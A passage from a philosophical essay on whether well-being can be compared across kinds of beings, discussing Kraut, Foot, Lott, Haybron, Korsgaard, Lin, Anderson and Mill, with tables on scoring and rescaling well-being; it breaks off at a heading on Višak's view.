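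One of Kraut's test cases is a version of the soul's choice between a human life and the very long life of an oyster. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued in *The Nature of Existence* (1927) that a long enough oyster-like life would be better than even the best human life of limited length. For example, if a wonderful human life contains 1,000 units of good a year for 85 years, and the oyster's life contains one unit a year, the oyster's total exceeds the human's after 85,000 years.

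Kraut considers several ways to resist this conclusion. Perhaps the oyster's pleasures can't be added together, because it has no conception of itself as lasting from one day to the next. Perhaps its pleasure stops being good for it after a while. Or perhaps each further year adds less than the one before. If the first year added one unit and every later year added half as much as the previous one, the total would never reach two.

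Kraut prefers to say that the two lives contain goods of different orders. A good belongs to a higher order than another if a sufficient amount of it is better than *any* amount of the other. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. The first is the worse student, no matter how many C papers he writes. Kraut calls goods of different orders incommensurable, because we have no common measure for working out how many of the lower goods would make up for the higher ones. But he still ranks the best human lives above the oyster's, however long the oyster lives.

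The later theory therefore does allow comparisons across kinds. Reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes Kraut's statement that pleasure "cannot vary in value simply in virtue of what sort of creature feels it". Kraut also holds that a contented infant and a contented adult with severe dementia are equally well off if their experiences are alike. A being's kind matters only because it limits which experiences it can have. But the theory no longer obviously extends to all living things, since a ficus has no experiences.

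McMahan doubts that simple pleasures have as little value as Kraut claims. A castaway on a warm island who does little but bask, swim and eat coconuts may have a life worth living, and at some moments lying in the sun is better than listening to great music. McMahan grants that this is compatible with ranking a sufficient amount of the best music above any amount of sunbathing. His deeper disagreement is about dementia, which he thinks can be bad for someone who was once a rational person even if the same experiences would be good for an infant. If so, well-being depends on more than experience, and two beings could have identical experiences without being equally well off.

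Kraut's argument for the ranking is also hard to extend beyond oysters. He says the ranking needs no further explanation, because we know from our own experience that the higher goods are better. This is somewhat persuasive for the oyster, because people know what a mild, pleasant taste is like and can imagine a life containing nothing else. But they don't know what it is like to follow a scent across a hillside as a dog does. Tomlin thinks adults can't even recover what it was like to be a small child. He remembers being frightened at the age of four when his father shaved off his beard, but when he tries to recall how it felt, he uses concepts he didn't have then. Humans are in a worse position to judge the experiences of a sheepdog, and probably worse still to judge those of a digital mind, if they are of kinds no human has had.

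Even where the ranking is secure, it shows only which life is better. If no quantity of the oyster's pleasure equals a good human life, then no multiple expresses how much better off the human is. On this view, a digital mind with goods of a still higher order might be better off than any human, but it would make no sense to call it a thousand times better off.

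## Being good for a creature and being a good creature of its kind

Foot's account of natural goodness may not tell us anything about well-being. Von Kriegstein thinks that Foot, Thompson and Hursthouse are developing a concept of being a good member of a kind, and are not taking part in the debate about well-being. If he is right, the sheepdog could be an excellent dog and the woman a human being with several defects, but we couldn't infer from this how well either of them is doing.

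Foot wrote that there must be a "systematic connection" between natural goodness and benefit, but that an excellent creature does not always benefit from its excellence. For example, the swiftest deer can run ahead of the others and fall into a hunter's trap. A bee that stings a gardener is behaving as a good bee should, but may cause the nest to be destroyed. Foot also changed her mind about whether human virtues always benefit the person who has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in the 1950s that they do, but by 1978 she thought that justice and charity might sometimes benefit only other people.

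### Lott's four notions

In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, the philosopher Micah Lott tries to work out how what is good for a creature is connected to its being a good creature of its kind. He finds four notions of goodness in Philippa Foot's work. *The good of* a kind is its characteristic way of living, which natural-historical judgments such as "The wolf hunts in packs" describe. An individual is *good as* a member of its kind if its parts and capacities are sound by the standard of that way of living. Something is *good for* an individual if it helps the individual live that way. *Goods* are things a creature is right to pursue or enjoy, such as friendship in a human life. Lott separates goods from what is good for an individual because thinking that someone is right to want something is different from thinking that it benefits her, but he leaves the notion of goods largely undeveloped.

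Lott thinks the link between being a good deer and what is good for a deer is conceptual, not statistical. He disagrees with some readers, who take the deer example to show that being a good deer is usually good for a deer, with unlucky exceptions. His argument depends on the difference between having a well-formed capacity and being able to exercise it. An elephant at the bottom of the Indian Ocean may have good lungs, but it can't breathe. Aristotelians call the sound capacity "first actuality" and its exercise "second actuality".

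The argument has three steps:

1. What benefits an organism is whatever helps to bring about or maintain the good of its kind in its own life.
2. The good of an organism consists in the unimpeded exercise of its characteristic capacities.
3. An organism can exercise those capacities properly only if they are well formed, and having them well formed is what makes it good as a member of its kind.

So being a good deer is part of what a deer needs to do well. The trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from living as deer do. If the trap also breaks a leg, it damages a capacity the deer would need even after escaping.

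A creature therefore needs excellence to do fully well, but it also needs surroundings that let it exercise that excellence. Lott applies this to a person who refuses to serve an evil regime and spends years in solitary confinement, with nothing to read and nobody to talk to. Her character may be admirable, but she has hardly any opportunity to exercise it, so her life goes badly. The woman who lost her job may be in a milder version of this position, because unemployment doesn't make her a worse human being but may deprive her of activities in which she would use her powers.

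### Zoo wolves and fighting elk

Wolves in a zoo get healthy food without the difficulty and danger of hunting. This seems good for them, although being fed by a keeper is not part of the life of the wolf. Lott replies that the food benefits a wolf because it keeps the wolf's organs and activities going, and that whether something is food or poison for it depends on how wolves digest. The lack of hunting is not a benefit in itself, and in that respect the zoo wolf is worse off than a wild one.

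This is a good answer about the food, but it doesn't tell us whether the zoo wolf is better off overall. That would require weighing safety and regular meals against idleness, and Lott doesn't give weights for his four notions. Foot's remark that a predator in a zoo might be better off without its fierceness is also awkward for Lott, since lacking fierceness is a defect in a predator. He could reply that the tame animal only copes better with a situation in which it already can't live as its kind does.

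Elk raise the opposite problem, because part of their characteristic life seems to be bad for them. Bull elk fight each autumn for control of a harem, and some are injured or killed. Lott argues that fighting is good for a bull elk because it exercises capacities he should have, while a wound is bad for him because it impedes his other activities.

Lott considers whether elk would be better off with a safer way of breeding, and argues that the good of a kind need not be a way of life that keeps its members safe. What counts as an injury to an elk depends on what elk characteristically do, so a safer way of breeding would be better for them only if it left them freer to do the other things elk do. Some changes would be too great to count as improvements for elk. Lott's example is settling disputes by parliamentary debate and a vote, which would not be good for an elk because no creature that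 could live that way would be an elk.

A further difficulty is that each bull is trying to stop his rivals from breeding. Lott considers whether the losers might lose nothing, as a sterile worker bee loses nothing by having no offspring. He rejects this because the losing elk has the capacity to breed and is trying to use it. He accepts that in some species one animal may live well by preventing others from doing so. He doesn't believe this is true of humans, but admits that the connections between his four notions don't rule it out.

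Foot's bee is a harder case than the elk. A bull can fight and come away unhurt, but a honeybee normally dies if it stings a person, even though stinging is characteristic of its kind. Lott could say that a life cut short by stinging is the good of a honeybee. But anyone who thinks the bee would have been better off not stinging will reject the first step of his argument, which defines benefit by reference to the life of the kind. The conceptual link follows from that definition, so the argument can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that a creature benefits from living as its kind does.

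### Cases in which the two seem to come apart

Much of the case for separating a creature's well-being from its being a good creature of its kind comes from human examples. In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron (2007) argues that well-being does not consist, even partly, in excellence or virtue. One of his examples is Genghis Khan, who directed the slaughter of tens of millions of people, apparently in keeping with his culture's moral code. Khan had a relatively long life that seems to have been successful on his own terms, and Haybron sees little reason to deny that it went very well for him.

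Aristotelians often reply that a person with no real concern for others leads a stunted life. Haybron grants that many people share this intuition, but thinks it shows only that well-being requires enough moral commitment for a full and rich life. A slaveholder in the American South might have had that much moral commitment, along with a loving family and the respect of his neighbours. No decent parent would want such a life for a child, but parents want their children to be good people as well as to have well-being.

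Foot took a different view of a similar case. She asked Voorhoeve to consider Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, and to suppose that somebody had let them go on enjoying their crimes. She thought we would not say this person had benefited them. Since benefiting people means doing something for their good, she concluded that we have a conception of the human good that excludes the pursuit of evil. But Haybron's distinction between a good life and a life that is good for the person living it suggests another explanation. We may be reluctant to use the word "benefit" because the Wests' pleasures were so horrible, not because we think they gained nothing. The example is therefore fairly weak evidence for Foot's conclusion.

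Haybron retells a less extreme example from L. W. Sumner. A talented but miserable philosopher leaves the profession for an easygoing life that uses his abilities much less, and becomes far happier. He seems better off, although his life now contains less excellence. An Aristotelian might answer that real excellence requires taking pleasure in what one does, or that the philosopher had already failed by choosing a career that suited him so badly. Haybron replies that Sumner's example requires only that the academic life had more excellence than the easygoing one, not that it was perfect. If someone washes a leper out of compassion but takes no pleasure in it, the act still has some virtue. And a person can do excellent work in a career they were unwise to choose.

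Haybron's main example is Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62 who is about to retire to Tuscany with her husband, near her daughter and grandchildren. A political crisis breaks out overseas, and she agrees to take a demanding post, which she fills admirably for six years. She then has five quieter years of retirement before she dies of a stroke, which would have killed her at the same time whatever she had chosen. Haybron thinks she chose the more excellent life and gave up some well-being for it. If her colleagues took her decision for granted, she would be right to feel slighted, and that feeling would make little sense if she had sacrificed nothing.

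Another of his cases suggests that "excellence" can mean two different things. Frank, a successful artist with many friends and hobbies, adopts a severely disabled child whose parents have died. Caring for the boy leaves Frank little time for anything else. His life becomes more admirable, but he exercises fewer of his powers. If excellence means being admirable, the view implausibly implies that Frank is better off for having more of it. If it means exercising one's powers, the view gives a more believable account of Frank's well-being but is no longer closely tied to moral virtue. Only the second meaning helps us compare humans with other animals, since we don't expect moral virtue from an animal such as a sheepdog.

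### Replies on behalf of the Aristotelians

Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, accepts that Angela would be better off retiring but denies that this refutes perfectionism. Haybron assumes that the best choice for her is the one with the most excellence from now on, but Kauppinen thinks we should look at her whole life, including the past. Angela has spent decades exercising her practical intelligence and has given much less attention to her family and leisure, so retirement would make her life more balanced. He contrasts her with another diplomat who has taken it easy throughout her career and never had the chance to show what she could do. It seems better for this second diplomat to take the post.

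He illustrates the idea with three unnamed capacities, each scored from 0 to 100 over a lifetime. He weights each score by how central the capacity is to human nature, adds up the results, and subtracts a penalty for imbalance, which is the sum of the three scores' distances from their average.

| | Takes the post | Retires early |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity A (weight 1.5) | 80 | 60 |
| Capacity B (weight 1) | 50 | 50 |
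| Capacity C (weight 0.8) | 20 | 37 |
| Weighted total | 186 | 169.6 |
| Average of the three scores | 50 | 49 |
| Penalty for imbalance | 60 | 24 |
| Final score | 126 | 145.6 |

Kauppinen gives the penalty for retiring as 25 and the final score as 144.6. This small arithmetic slip doesn't affect the ranking, but the size of the penalty does. If we subtracted only 40 per cent of it, the post would score 162 and retirement 160, and Angela would be better off working. Kauppinen offers the formula only as a simple illustration, and it does show that a perfectionist can consistently recommend retirement. But he has no independent reason for this particular penalty, so it seems to rest on our belief that Angela would be better off in Tuscany.

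His reply also doesn't resolve the case of Genghis Khan. Kauppinen doesn't assume that excellence must be moral, so he could allow that Genghis Khan flourished. Foot could not say this without giving up her account of the human good.

Toner (2006), in *Aristotelian Well-Being*, responds to Sumner's complaint that Aristotle directs people towards perfection rather than their own well-being. Toner grants that perfection is the aim but argues that it includes well-being. This would answer the complaint, since someone who achieved perfection would have well-being too. But if well-being is only one part of perfection, a person might fall short in some other part and be no worse off, so a standard for perfection would not automatically measure well-being.

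Sumner holds that a theory of well-being must not pick out some kinds of human life as richer in well-being than others. Kraut rejects this restriction on method, though he agrees that many different kinds of life are good for people.

### Success and performance

Haybron also has a more theoretical argument. He calls well-being a *success value*, because it concerns how far an organism achieves its goals, and excellence a *performance value*, because it concerns doing things well or being a good example of one's kind. We sympathise with those who lack well-being and admire those who have excellence. We use judgments of well-being to decide who needs help, and judgments of excellence to decide whom to trust, befriend or marry. Haybron concludes that well-being can't consist in excellence, since a person can fulfil a capacity without wanting to and while feeling only revulsion.

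But he uses "goals" broadly enough to include desires, tendencies to respond with pleasure or distress, and perhaps an organism's tendencies to grow and develop. If those last tendencies count, much of Kraut's theory fits Haybron's description of a success value. A sheepdog bred to run and herd, and eager to do both, succeeds by exercising its powers. So the argument works best for people, whose goals can be very different from what is characteristic of their species.

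Haybron also describes a principle that would exclude kind-relative well-being, namely that what ultimately benefits me must depend on what I am like and not on what other members of my class are like. A desire theorist can accept this principle, because on that theory friendship is good for me only if I want it. On the Aristotelian view, friendship is good for me mainly because human beings characteristically have friends. Haybron thinks the Aristotelian view is problematic but doesn't argue against it at length, and he mentions what may be its best support. Being born blind seems a great loss to a human being whatever that person wants, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what human lives are usually like.

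People find it sad if a lion never gets to hunt. Haybron thinks this is because the lion is missing out on part of a full life for a lion, not because it has failed to be an excellent one. A lion's kind could therefore determine which goods make up its well-being even if its well-being has nothing to do with excellence. Haybron himself prefers a different theory. His *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008) bases well-being on self-fulfilment, which consists partly in authentic happiness.

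### Doing without "good for"

In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2020) avoids the question by rejecting the term "good for", arguing that it adds nothing useful to ethics if it is supposed to name a special kind of value. If it means that a thing is good because of some relation to you, such as satisfying your desires or suiting your nature, then that relation could also make the thing simply good. If the value itself is supposed to be relative to you, Hurka thinks that nobody has explained what this means or what difference it would make to how we should act.

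Hurka also argues that we can't compare different beings using "good for" alone. Suppose a plant and a human being have each developed their capacities to 80 per cent of the maximum. Kraut thinks we should save the human rather than the plant, because her flourishing is better for her than the plant's is for the plant. Hurka asks what could make one flourishing better than the other if both have developed to the same degree. He thinks we must be assuming that human capacities are simply better, and "simply better" is not relative to anyone.

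This is a serious problem for a theory that recognises only degrees of development. But a value's being relative to someone doesn't by itself prevent comparison. One traveller can be nearer to Paris than another is to Rome, because both relations are distances. Hurka's example shows that a kind-relative theory needs a common measure, as distance is for the travellers, and the percentages don't seem to be enough. If he is right that the only basic value is simple goodness, we could at least ask whether the woman's life contains more of it than the dog's. But we would no longer be asking which life is better for the one who lives it, in the sense most theorists of well-being intend.

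### What this means for comparing kinds

If what is good for a creature is entirely separate from what makes it a good creature of its kind, then we can learn nothing about well-being from the fact that standards of excellence can't be compared. There may be no answer to whether a cook is better at cooking than a surgeon is at surgery, but we can still ask which of them is healthier. Likewise, the dog and the woman might be excellent or defective by unrelated standards and still differ in how much they enjoy their lives or get what they want.

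If Lott is right that being good for a creature is inseparable from being a good creature of its kind, we cannot compare the dog and the woman by treating well-being as a separate quantity measurable in both. To benefit the dog is to further the life of a dog, and to benefit the woman is to further a human life. If the standards for these lives are incomparable, well-being may be incomparable too. But there might still be a way to compare the dog's success by one standard with the woman's success by the other, and the argument for incomparability has to rule that out.

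Haybron's lion shows another possibility, that an animal might do well by enjoying the goods characteristic of its kind. Its well-being would then still be relative to its kind, but would not consist in excellence. The problem of comparison remains, but is slightly milder, because dogs and humans may share some goods, such as play and companionship. This view is also easier to defend than Foot's. Genghis Khan may have had many of the goods of a human life, and Angela gave some of them up, so neither is a counterexample to it.

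## The argument that different kinds cannot be compared

Hurka's example of a plant and a human being, each developed to 80 per cent, suggested that a kind-relative theory needs a common measure before it can compare them. According to the argument for incomparability, there is no such measure:

1. How well a being is doing depends only on how far it meets the standard for its kind.
2. Different kinds have different standards, and there is no further standard above them.
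3. One being is better off than another, worse off or equally well off only if a single standard applies to both.
4. So no being is better off than, worse off than or as well off as a being of another kind.

The argument works whether the standard in premise 1 is that of a good member of the kind, which fits Lott's view, or a full share of the goods characteristic of the kind, which fits Haybron's view of the lion.

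The argument needs the second half of premise 2 because two different standards may be applications of a more general one. Swimming and running have very different rules, but the shortest time wins in both, so we can say that one athlete was faster than another. If the standards for dogs and humans also shared a more general standard, premise 3 would not prevent a comparison.

The conclusion also rules out the claim that a thriving dog is doing just as well as a thriving human, since that is a comparison too. But it doesn't rule out parity, a relation proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang that holds between comparable things when neither is better and they aren't equal. The argument would exclude parity only if premise 3 were extended to cover it.

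### Good knives and large mice

A point about grammar gives the argument some support. Peter Geach, from whom Foot took the remark about bees and stings, distinguished two sorts of adjective in *Good and Evil* (1956). He points out that "This is a red car" splits into "This is red" and "This is a car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can work out that it is a red car. They could not work out in this way that it is a *good* car. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is attributive too, since otherwise a big flea would be a big animal.

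Geach concludes that a thing can only be a good or bad such-and-such, never just good or bad, even when the speaker leaves out the noun. The qualities that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, and people who don't know what a hygrometer is for don't know what a good one would be like. He says the same of events. Caesar's murder, he writes, was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event.

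If "doing well" works the same way, "The sheepdog is doing well" is short for "The sheepdog is doing well as a dog". "The sheepdog is doing better than the woman" then seems to be missing a noun. Neither "dog" nor "human being" can supply it, because neither applies to both of them.

But this can't be enough to rule out comparison, because "large" is also attributive. Suppose a mouse weighs 30 grams when most mice weigh 20, and an elephant weighs 3,000 kilograms when most elephants weigh 4,000. The mouse is large for a mouse and the elephant is small for an elephant, but the elephant is still larger than the mouse. Each animal has a weight, and we work out whether it is large *for its kind* by comparing that weight with the usual one.

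The goodness of knives and poems seems different from size, because there is no shared quantity that we measure in a knife and a poem to work out that each is good. If well-being is like size, the standards for dogs and humans are two ways of describing positions on one scale. If it is like the goodness of knives and poems, there is no such scale.

The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because most people would agree that a great sonnet is better as a poem than a blunt, rusty knife is as a knife. They are probably comparing how close each comes to the best of its kind, so knives and poems do share a rough scale. The proportional scores for the sheepdog and the woman were a more exact version of that scale. But knives and poems have no well-being, so this example doesn't show whether a being that comes closer to the best of its kind is also better off.

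Geach argues that "good" can have one meaning although good knives and good stomachs have different qualities. He compares it to "the square of", which isn't ambiguous even though we double 2 to get its square and triple 3. This answers philosophers who thought that "good" must either name one shared quality or merely express approval. The analogy also shows that a rule that works differently on different inputs may still produce results on one scale, since the square of 3 is greater than the square of 2. Geach had no need to discuss this, but it means that his point about grammar supports the claim that standards vary with the kind without giving any reason to think that nothing connects them.

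### Taylor and Korsgaard on other animals

The American philosopher Paul Taylor used similar ideas to attack the belief that humans are superior to other living things. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, sets out the main argument of Taylor's book *Respect for Nature* (1986), which is that humans belong to the Earth's community of life, that all its members depend on one another, and that every organism is a "teleological centre of life", pursuing its own good in its own way. Taylor did not think these claims strictly prove anything about superiority, but he thought anyone who accepts them would find it unreasonable to regard humans as superior. He asked, for example, whether the capacity for rational thought is better than the ability to see a mouse at two hundred yards. Anderson answers that such eyesight matters more for an eagle and rational thought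 matters more for us.

Louis Lombardi objected that living things differ in the range of their capacities, and that a wider range gives a being greater inherent worth. Replying in *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, Taylor (1984) grants that Lombardi had shown how someone could think of humans this way, but denies that he had given any reason to believe it. For Taylor, an organism has worth because its capacities work together in a way that gives it a good of its own. Every organism meets that condition, so he thought none could have more worth than another.

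Taylor concluded that all living things have *equal* worth. Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?*, points out that this doesn't follow from rejecting human superiority. We might just as well conclude that humans are inferior or, more plausibly, that humans and other living things are "noncomparable". If their capacities were comparable, Schmidtz thinks it would be a fluke for every species to come out exactly equal. So Taylor's reasons fit incomparability at least as well as equality. However, they concern worth rather than well-being, and we can tell that a happy person is better off than a miserable one even if the two have the same worth.

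The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends animals' moral claims in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), partly by drawing on Aristotle's idea that a thing's good is to function well. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) explains that goodness and importance are "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone and whatever is important must be important *to* someone. On her view, it makes no sense to say that people are more important than other animals, because there is no point of view from which we could rank the creatures themselves.

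She applies a similar argument to the question of who is better off in *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* (2018), an essay for general readers in Prospect. She writes that people are "not even better off than the other animals" because "there are no grounds for making these comparisons at all", not exactly because the two are equal. A comparison, she argues, needs a standard that both things are subject to and that one of them meets more fully. This argument combines premise 3 with a denial that any suitable standard exists.

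Tethering alone would not establish this. Every debt is owed by someone, but we can still compare the sizes of two people's debts. In a review of the book, Sebo (2019) makes the related point that even if each pleasure is good only for the one who feels it, a total of pleasures could be good because the pleasures in it are good.

Korsgaard's case about well-being therefore depends more on the claim that what is good for a creature is relative to its nature. She argues that art, music and science, which people often cite as reasons human lives are better, are not good for animals that can't appreciate them, and that the animals' lives are no worse without them. Sebo illustrates her view with his dog, Smoky. On her view, a human life is better for Sebo, a dog's life is better for Smoky, and there is no common standard for judging which of them has the better life. Martha Nussbaum also judges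 an animal's life by the norm for its own species.

Korsgaard's position is less absolute than the argument's conclusion. Sebo reports that she allows some comparisons when the same things, such as food and water, are good for both creatures. At the end of the Prospect essay, she mentions that humans and other animals sometimes differ in "how good or bad" things can be for them. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she suggests that more may be at stake for animals with more unified selves, which might explain why we would sometimes give preference to a person.

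Korsgaard's remarks about death are also rather cautious. A 2019 review in The New York Review of Books quotes her reply to the claim that a rabbit's life matters less to the rabbit than yours does to you. She says that even if this is so, the rabbit's life contains everything of value to the rabbit, apart perhaps from what happens to her young. Korsgaard concludes that there is "something imponderable about these comparisons". The rabbit and the human each lose everything they have, so they lose equal shares, but the amounts they lose may or may not be equal. "Imponderable" could mean either that there is no answer or that we have no way to find it.

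### What a kind settles and what it leaves open

Korsgaard seems right that a dog is not deprived by having no music. But this judges the dog by the standard for dogs, and it doesn't settle whether a human who enjoys music is better off than the dog. A one-litre jug can be full and still hold less water than a full two-litre jug. Korsgaard would dislike the jug analogy, because she rejects the utilitarian picture of creatures as "receptacles" that matter only for the value they contain. But the objection assumes only that what is good for a creature comes in amounts, and someone who accepts this can still hold that creatures matter in their own right.

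A being's kind might therefore determine *which* things are good for it without determining the scale that measures *how much* good they do. Someone who rejects premise 1 on these grounds can still agree with nearly everything Foot and Korsgaard say about the differences between species. A cow and a cat need different diets, but if each diet is good for the animal because it relieves hunger and keeps it active, both animals can have these benefits.

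Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) extends this line of thought, defending a single theory of well-being for all beings, however different their natures and capacities. Applying different theories to different kinds of being has some odd results. Suppose hedonism were true of dogs and a desire theory were true of humans. The pleasure of lying in the sun would then be good in itself for the sheepdog, but good for the woman only if she wanted it. It is hard to see why being able to read and argue should make that difference.

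If Lin is right and the one true theory is hedonism, premises 1 and 2 are both false, because pleasure is a standard that applies to every kind. But a supporter of the argument can also be an invariabilist, since "living well as the kind of thing one is" is a single formula for all beings, just as "multiply the number by itself" is one rule for all numbers. Lin's thesis therefore doesn't refute the argument directly, but it does make it harder to defend, since we expect a theory of well-being to specify how much good things benefit a being as well as which things are good. An Aristotelian who says that well-being is the *share* of its potential that a being realises has given a measure that applies to every kind. One who refuses to give any such measure leaves unanswered many questions that most people think have answers.

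Anderson attacks premise 2 by arguing that the standards overlap. He thinks that health is the same good in a person and a pine tree, and that bodily pleasure is the same good in a person and a dog. He sorts these goods by Aristotle's three layers of human nature. We share nutrition and growth with all living things, and perception, desire and bodily pleasure with many animals. The third layer, which some other animals may share, includes knowledge, practical reason and the appreciation of beauty. Anderson then reinterprets Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. On his reading, Socrates is "the Swine-Plus", who has every sort of good that a pig has and other sorts as well.

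This way of ranking lets us put one being ahead of another without deciding how much knowledge is worth a given amount of pleasure, as long as the first has at least as much of every good as the second and also has a good that the second lacks. But few pairs of lives meet this condition. A dissatisfied Socrates has less of some of the shared goods than a satisfied pig, and Anderson admits that it might be better to be the healthy pig than a Socrates in hopeless, intense pain. The sheepdog has more company and exercise than the woman, while she has books and arguments, so neither life includes everything good in the other. Extra capacities also bring extra ways to suffer. Korsgaard, in *On the Value of People and Animals*, describes a utilitarian who thinks that a whipping would be worse for a human than for a dog because the human would also feel humiliated.

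Counting goods is also difficult. If every capacity brought a good with it, a flying fish would be superior to a herring, and we could give any organism as many goods as we liked by dividing its capacities finely enough. Anderson replies that only some capacities define goods, and he leaves the question of which ones largely to biology. This is close to the gap that Sobel found in Kraut's theory, and it matters here for the same reason. We need to know which capacities count before we can say that one being has more goods than another.

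The remaining part of Anderson's case still weakens premise 2. If a dog and a human can both be well fed or starving, rested or exhausted, then their standards share some content, and at least rough comparisons in those respects seem possible. Comparing their overall well-being would require much more.

### Judges who know both lives

Mill himself used a different method in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it, even when it brings more discontent. He extended the test to lives, arguing that a pig that disagreed with Socrates would know only its own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

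If the method works, premise 3 looks doubtful. Someone who has lived in both Lisbon and Oslo may prefer Lisbon without applying any measure of how good a city is. Economists likewise build utility scales by starting from people's choices and assigning numbers afterwards. Supporters of premise 3 could reply that the judge's preference *is* the common standard, but then they would have to withdraw premise 2, and the argument would still fail.

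The weak point in Mill's comparison is that Socrates, the judge, has never lived as a pig. He has eaten, slept and lain in the sun, but as a human being, with human senses and some idea of what else he might have been doing. Hauskeller, in *No Philosophy for Swine*, argues that Mill introduced the quality of pleasures partly to accommodate the belief that a human life is more valuable than an animal's, and that he failed to justify it.

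We could try to imagine a better judge, one who spends a year as a sheepdog and then a year as a woman. She could consider the question only in the second year, when she would have a woman's tastes and would probably remember the first year in terms that no dog would use. A judge with a third nature, neither canine nor human, would only add a third set of tastes. According to Sebo, Korsgaard also thinks that a dog altered enough to do better with a human life would be a different individual. If she is right, nobody could live both lives.

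That last claim is open to doubt, because a judge might need only accurate memories of both lives, not strict identity with both animals. In any case, the lack of a judge shows only that we can't use Mill's method to find out which life is better. The inside of the sun is hotter than the bottom of the sea, even though nobody has experienced both. To infer incomparability from the lack of a judge, we would have to add that a life is better only if some possible judge would prefer it. Mill treats the judges' preferences as evidence of higher quality, so he doesn't obviously need to accept this.

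### Comparing two human beings

The argument as stated allows comparisons between two humans, because the same standard applies to both. An argument that ruled out such comparisons would prove too much, since almost everyone believes that a lonely person in constant pain is worse off than a healthy, contented neighbour.

But the reasons for making the standard depend on the kind may also be reasons for making it depend on the individual. Kraut allows flourishing to vary from one child to another, and Moosavi would judge the two-legged goat by its own make-up. If we replace "kind" with "individual" throughout the argument, the premises are that how well a person is doing depends only on that person's own standard, that no further standard lies above these personal ones, and that comparing people requires such a standard. It follows that the person in constant pain is not worse off than the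 neighbour.

Since that is absurd, at least one premise of the revised argument is false. The obvious candidate is the claim that no standard lies above the personal ones, because pain, illness and loneliness seem bad for both people in the same way. But pain and illness also seem bad for a human and a dog in much the same way. An Aristotelian's best reply is probably that the human life form supplies a further standard for the two people, while nothing supplies one for the human and the dog. This reply keeps the argument from proving too much, but only for those who are willing to put the standard of the species above that of the individual in the case of Moosavi's goat.

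Some of Korsgaard's reasoning applies to any two creatures, including two humans. In *On the Value of People and Animals* she argues that what is good for you is no substitute for what is good for me. If I give up a small pleasure now for a greater one later, I am compensated, but if I lose a pleasure so that you can have a greater one, nobody is compensated, because you made no sacrifice and I got nothing in return. This is a powerful objection to trading one person's good for another's. But she assumes here that your pleasure may be greater than mine, so the argument can't show that the two are incomparable.

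### Giving each kind its own scale

The effect of premise 2 is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a dog realises 0.9 of its potential and a human realises 0.5. The dog then comes closer to full flourishing as a dog than the human does as a human. To compare their well-being, we have to convert each share into an amount. Let *s* be the share of its potential that a being realises, and let its well-being be *f*(*s*), where *f* is an increasing function that may differ between kinds.

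If the standards for dogs and humans are unconnected, so are the functions that assign their scores. We could double every human score and leave the dog's at 0.9. This human would then rise from 0.5 to 1.0 and pass the dog, but the rankings within each kind would stay the same. The dog's original lead was therefore only a product of the scoring.

How much we lose depends on how freely we may change each kind's scores. In the table, well-being starts equal to the shares above, and a negative score means a life worse for its owner than no life. If a kind has its "own unit", we may multiply its scores by any positive number, and if it has its "own zero", we may add any constant to them. "Yes" means that the statement remains true after every permitted change.

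| Statement | Any increasing function for each kind | Own unit, own zero | Own unit, shared zero | Shared unit, own zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog at 0.9 is better off than a dog at 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising from 0.6 to 0.8 helps a dog twice as much as rising from 0.8 to 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dog at 0.9 is three times as well off as a dog at 0.3 | No | No | Yes | No |
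| The dog at 0.9 is better off than the human at 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
| The dog at 0.9 is better off than a human at −0.2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Falling from 0.5 to 0.2 is worse for a human than falling from 0.9 to 0.8 is for a dog | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns of answers represent the strongest form of the argument, which allows no link between the kinds. Only statements comparing dogs with other dogs survive in those columns. The comparison between the dog at 0.9 and the human at 0.5 doesn't survive in any column.

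A shared zero allows some comparisons between kinds, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a good life into a bad one. A dog whose life is well worth living is then better off than a human whose life is unrelieved agony, whatever units we choose. This seems obviously true, but anyone who accepts the whole argument has to deny it. That is a good reason to think premise 2 is too strong, at least for beings that can suffer. A shared zero doesn't settle how to compare two lives that are both worth living.

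The last column suggests a way to reconcile Korsgaard's remarks. If well-being in humans and rabbits has a shared unit but separate zeros, a loss could be worse for a human than for a rabbit even though neither is better off than the other. Korsgaard doesn't describe her view in these terms, but she could consistently say both that more is sometimes at stake for humans and that humans are not better off. She would have to explain where the shared unit comes from and why the zero isn't shared too.

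Fixing both ends of each kind's scale, with 0 for a life that realises none of its potential and 1 for full flourishing, does not fully remove the freedom to rescale. If we raise every dog's score to the seventh power, 0 and 1 stay where they are and all dogs keep their order, but 0.9 becomes about 0.48, which is below the human's 0.5. To rule this out, we would also need equal steps in the share of potential realised to count as equal steps in well-being. Even then, writing "1" at the top of both scales doesn't show that a fully flourishing dog and a fully flourishing human are equally well off.

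## Whether full flourishing puts every kind at the same level

The philosopher Tatjana Višak thinks that a fully flourishing mouse and a fully flourishing human are equally well off. Like Korsgaard, she denies that our extra capacities make us better off than other animals, but unlike Korsgaard, she thinks well-being can be compared across species. In *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), she argues that beings of different species have the same capacity for well-being, whatever their cognitive capacities. In a review of the book, Faria (2024) quotes her claim that a happy mouse can be "just as well off as a happy human".

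### Equal or different capacities

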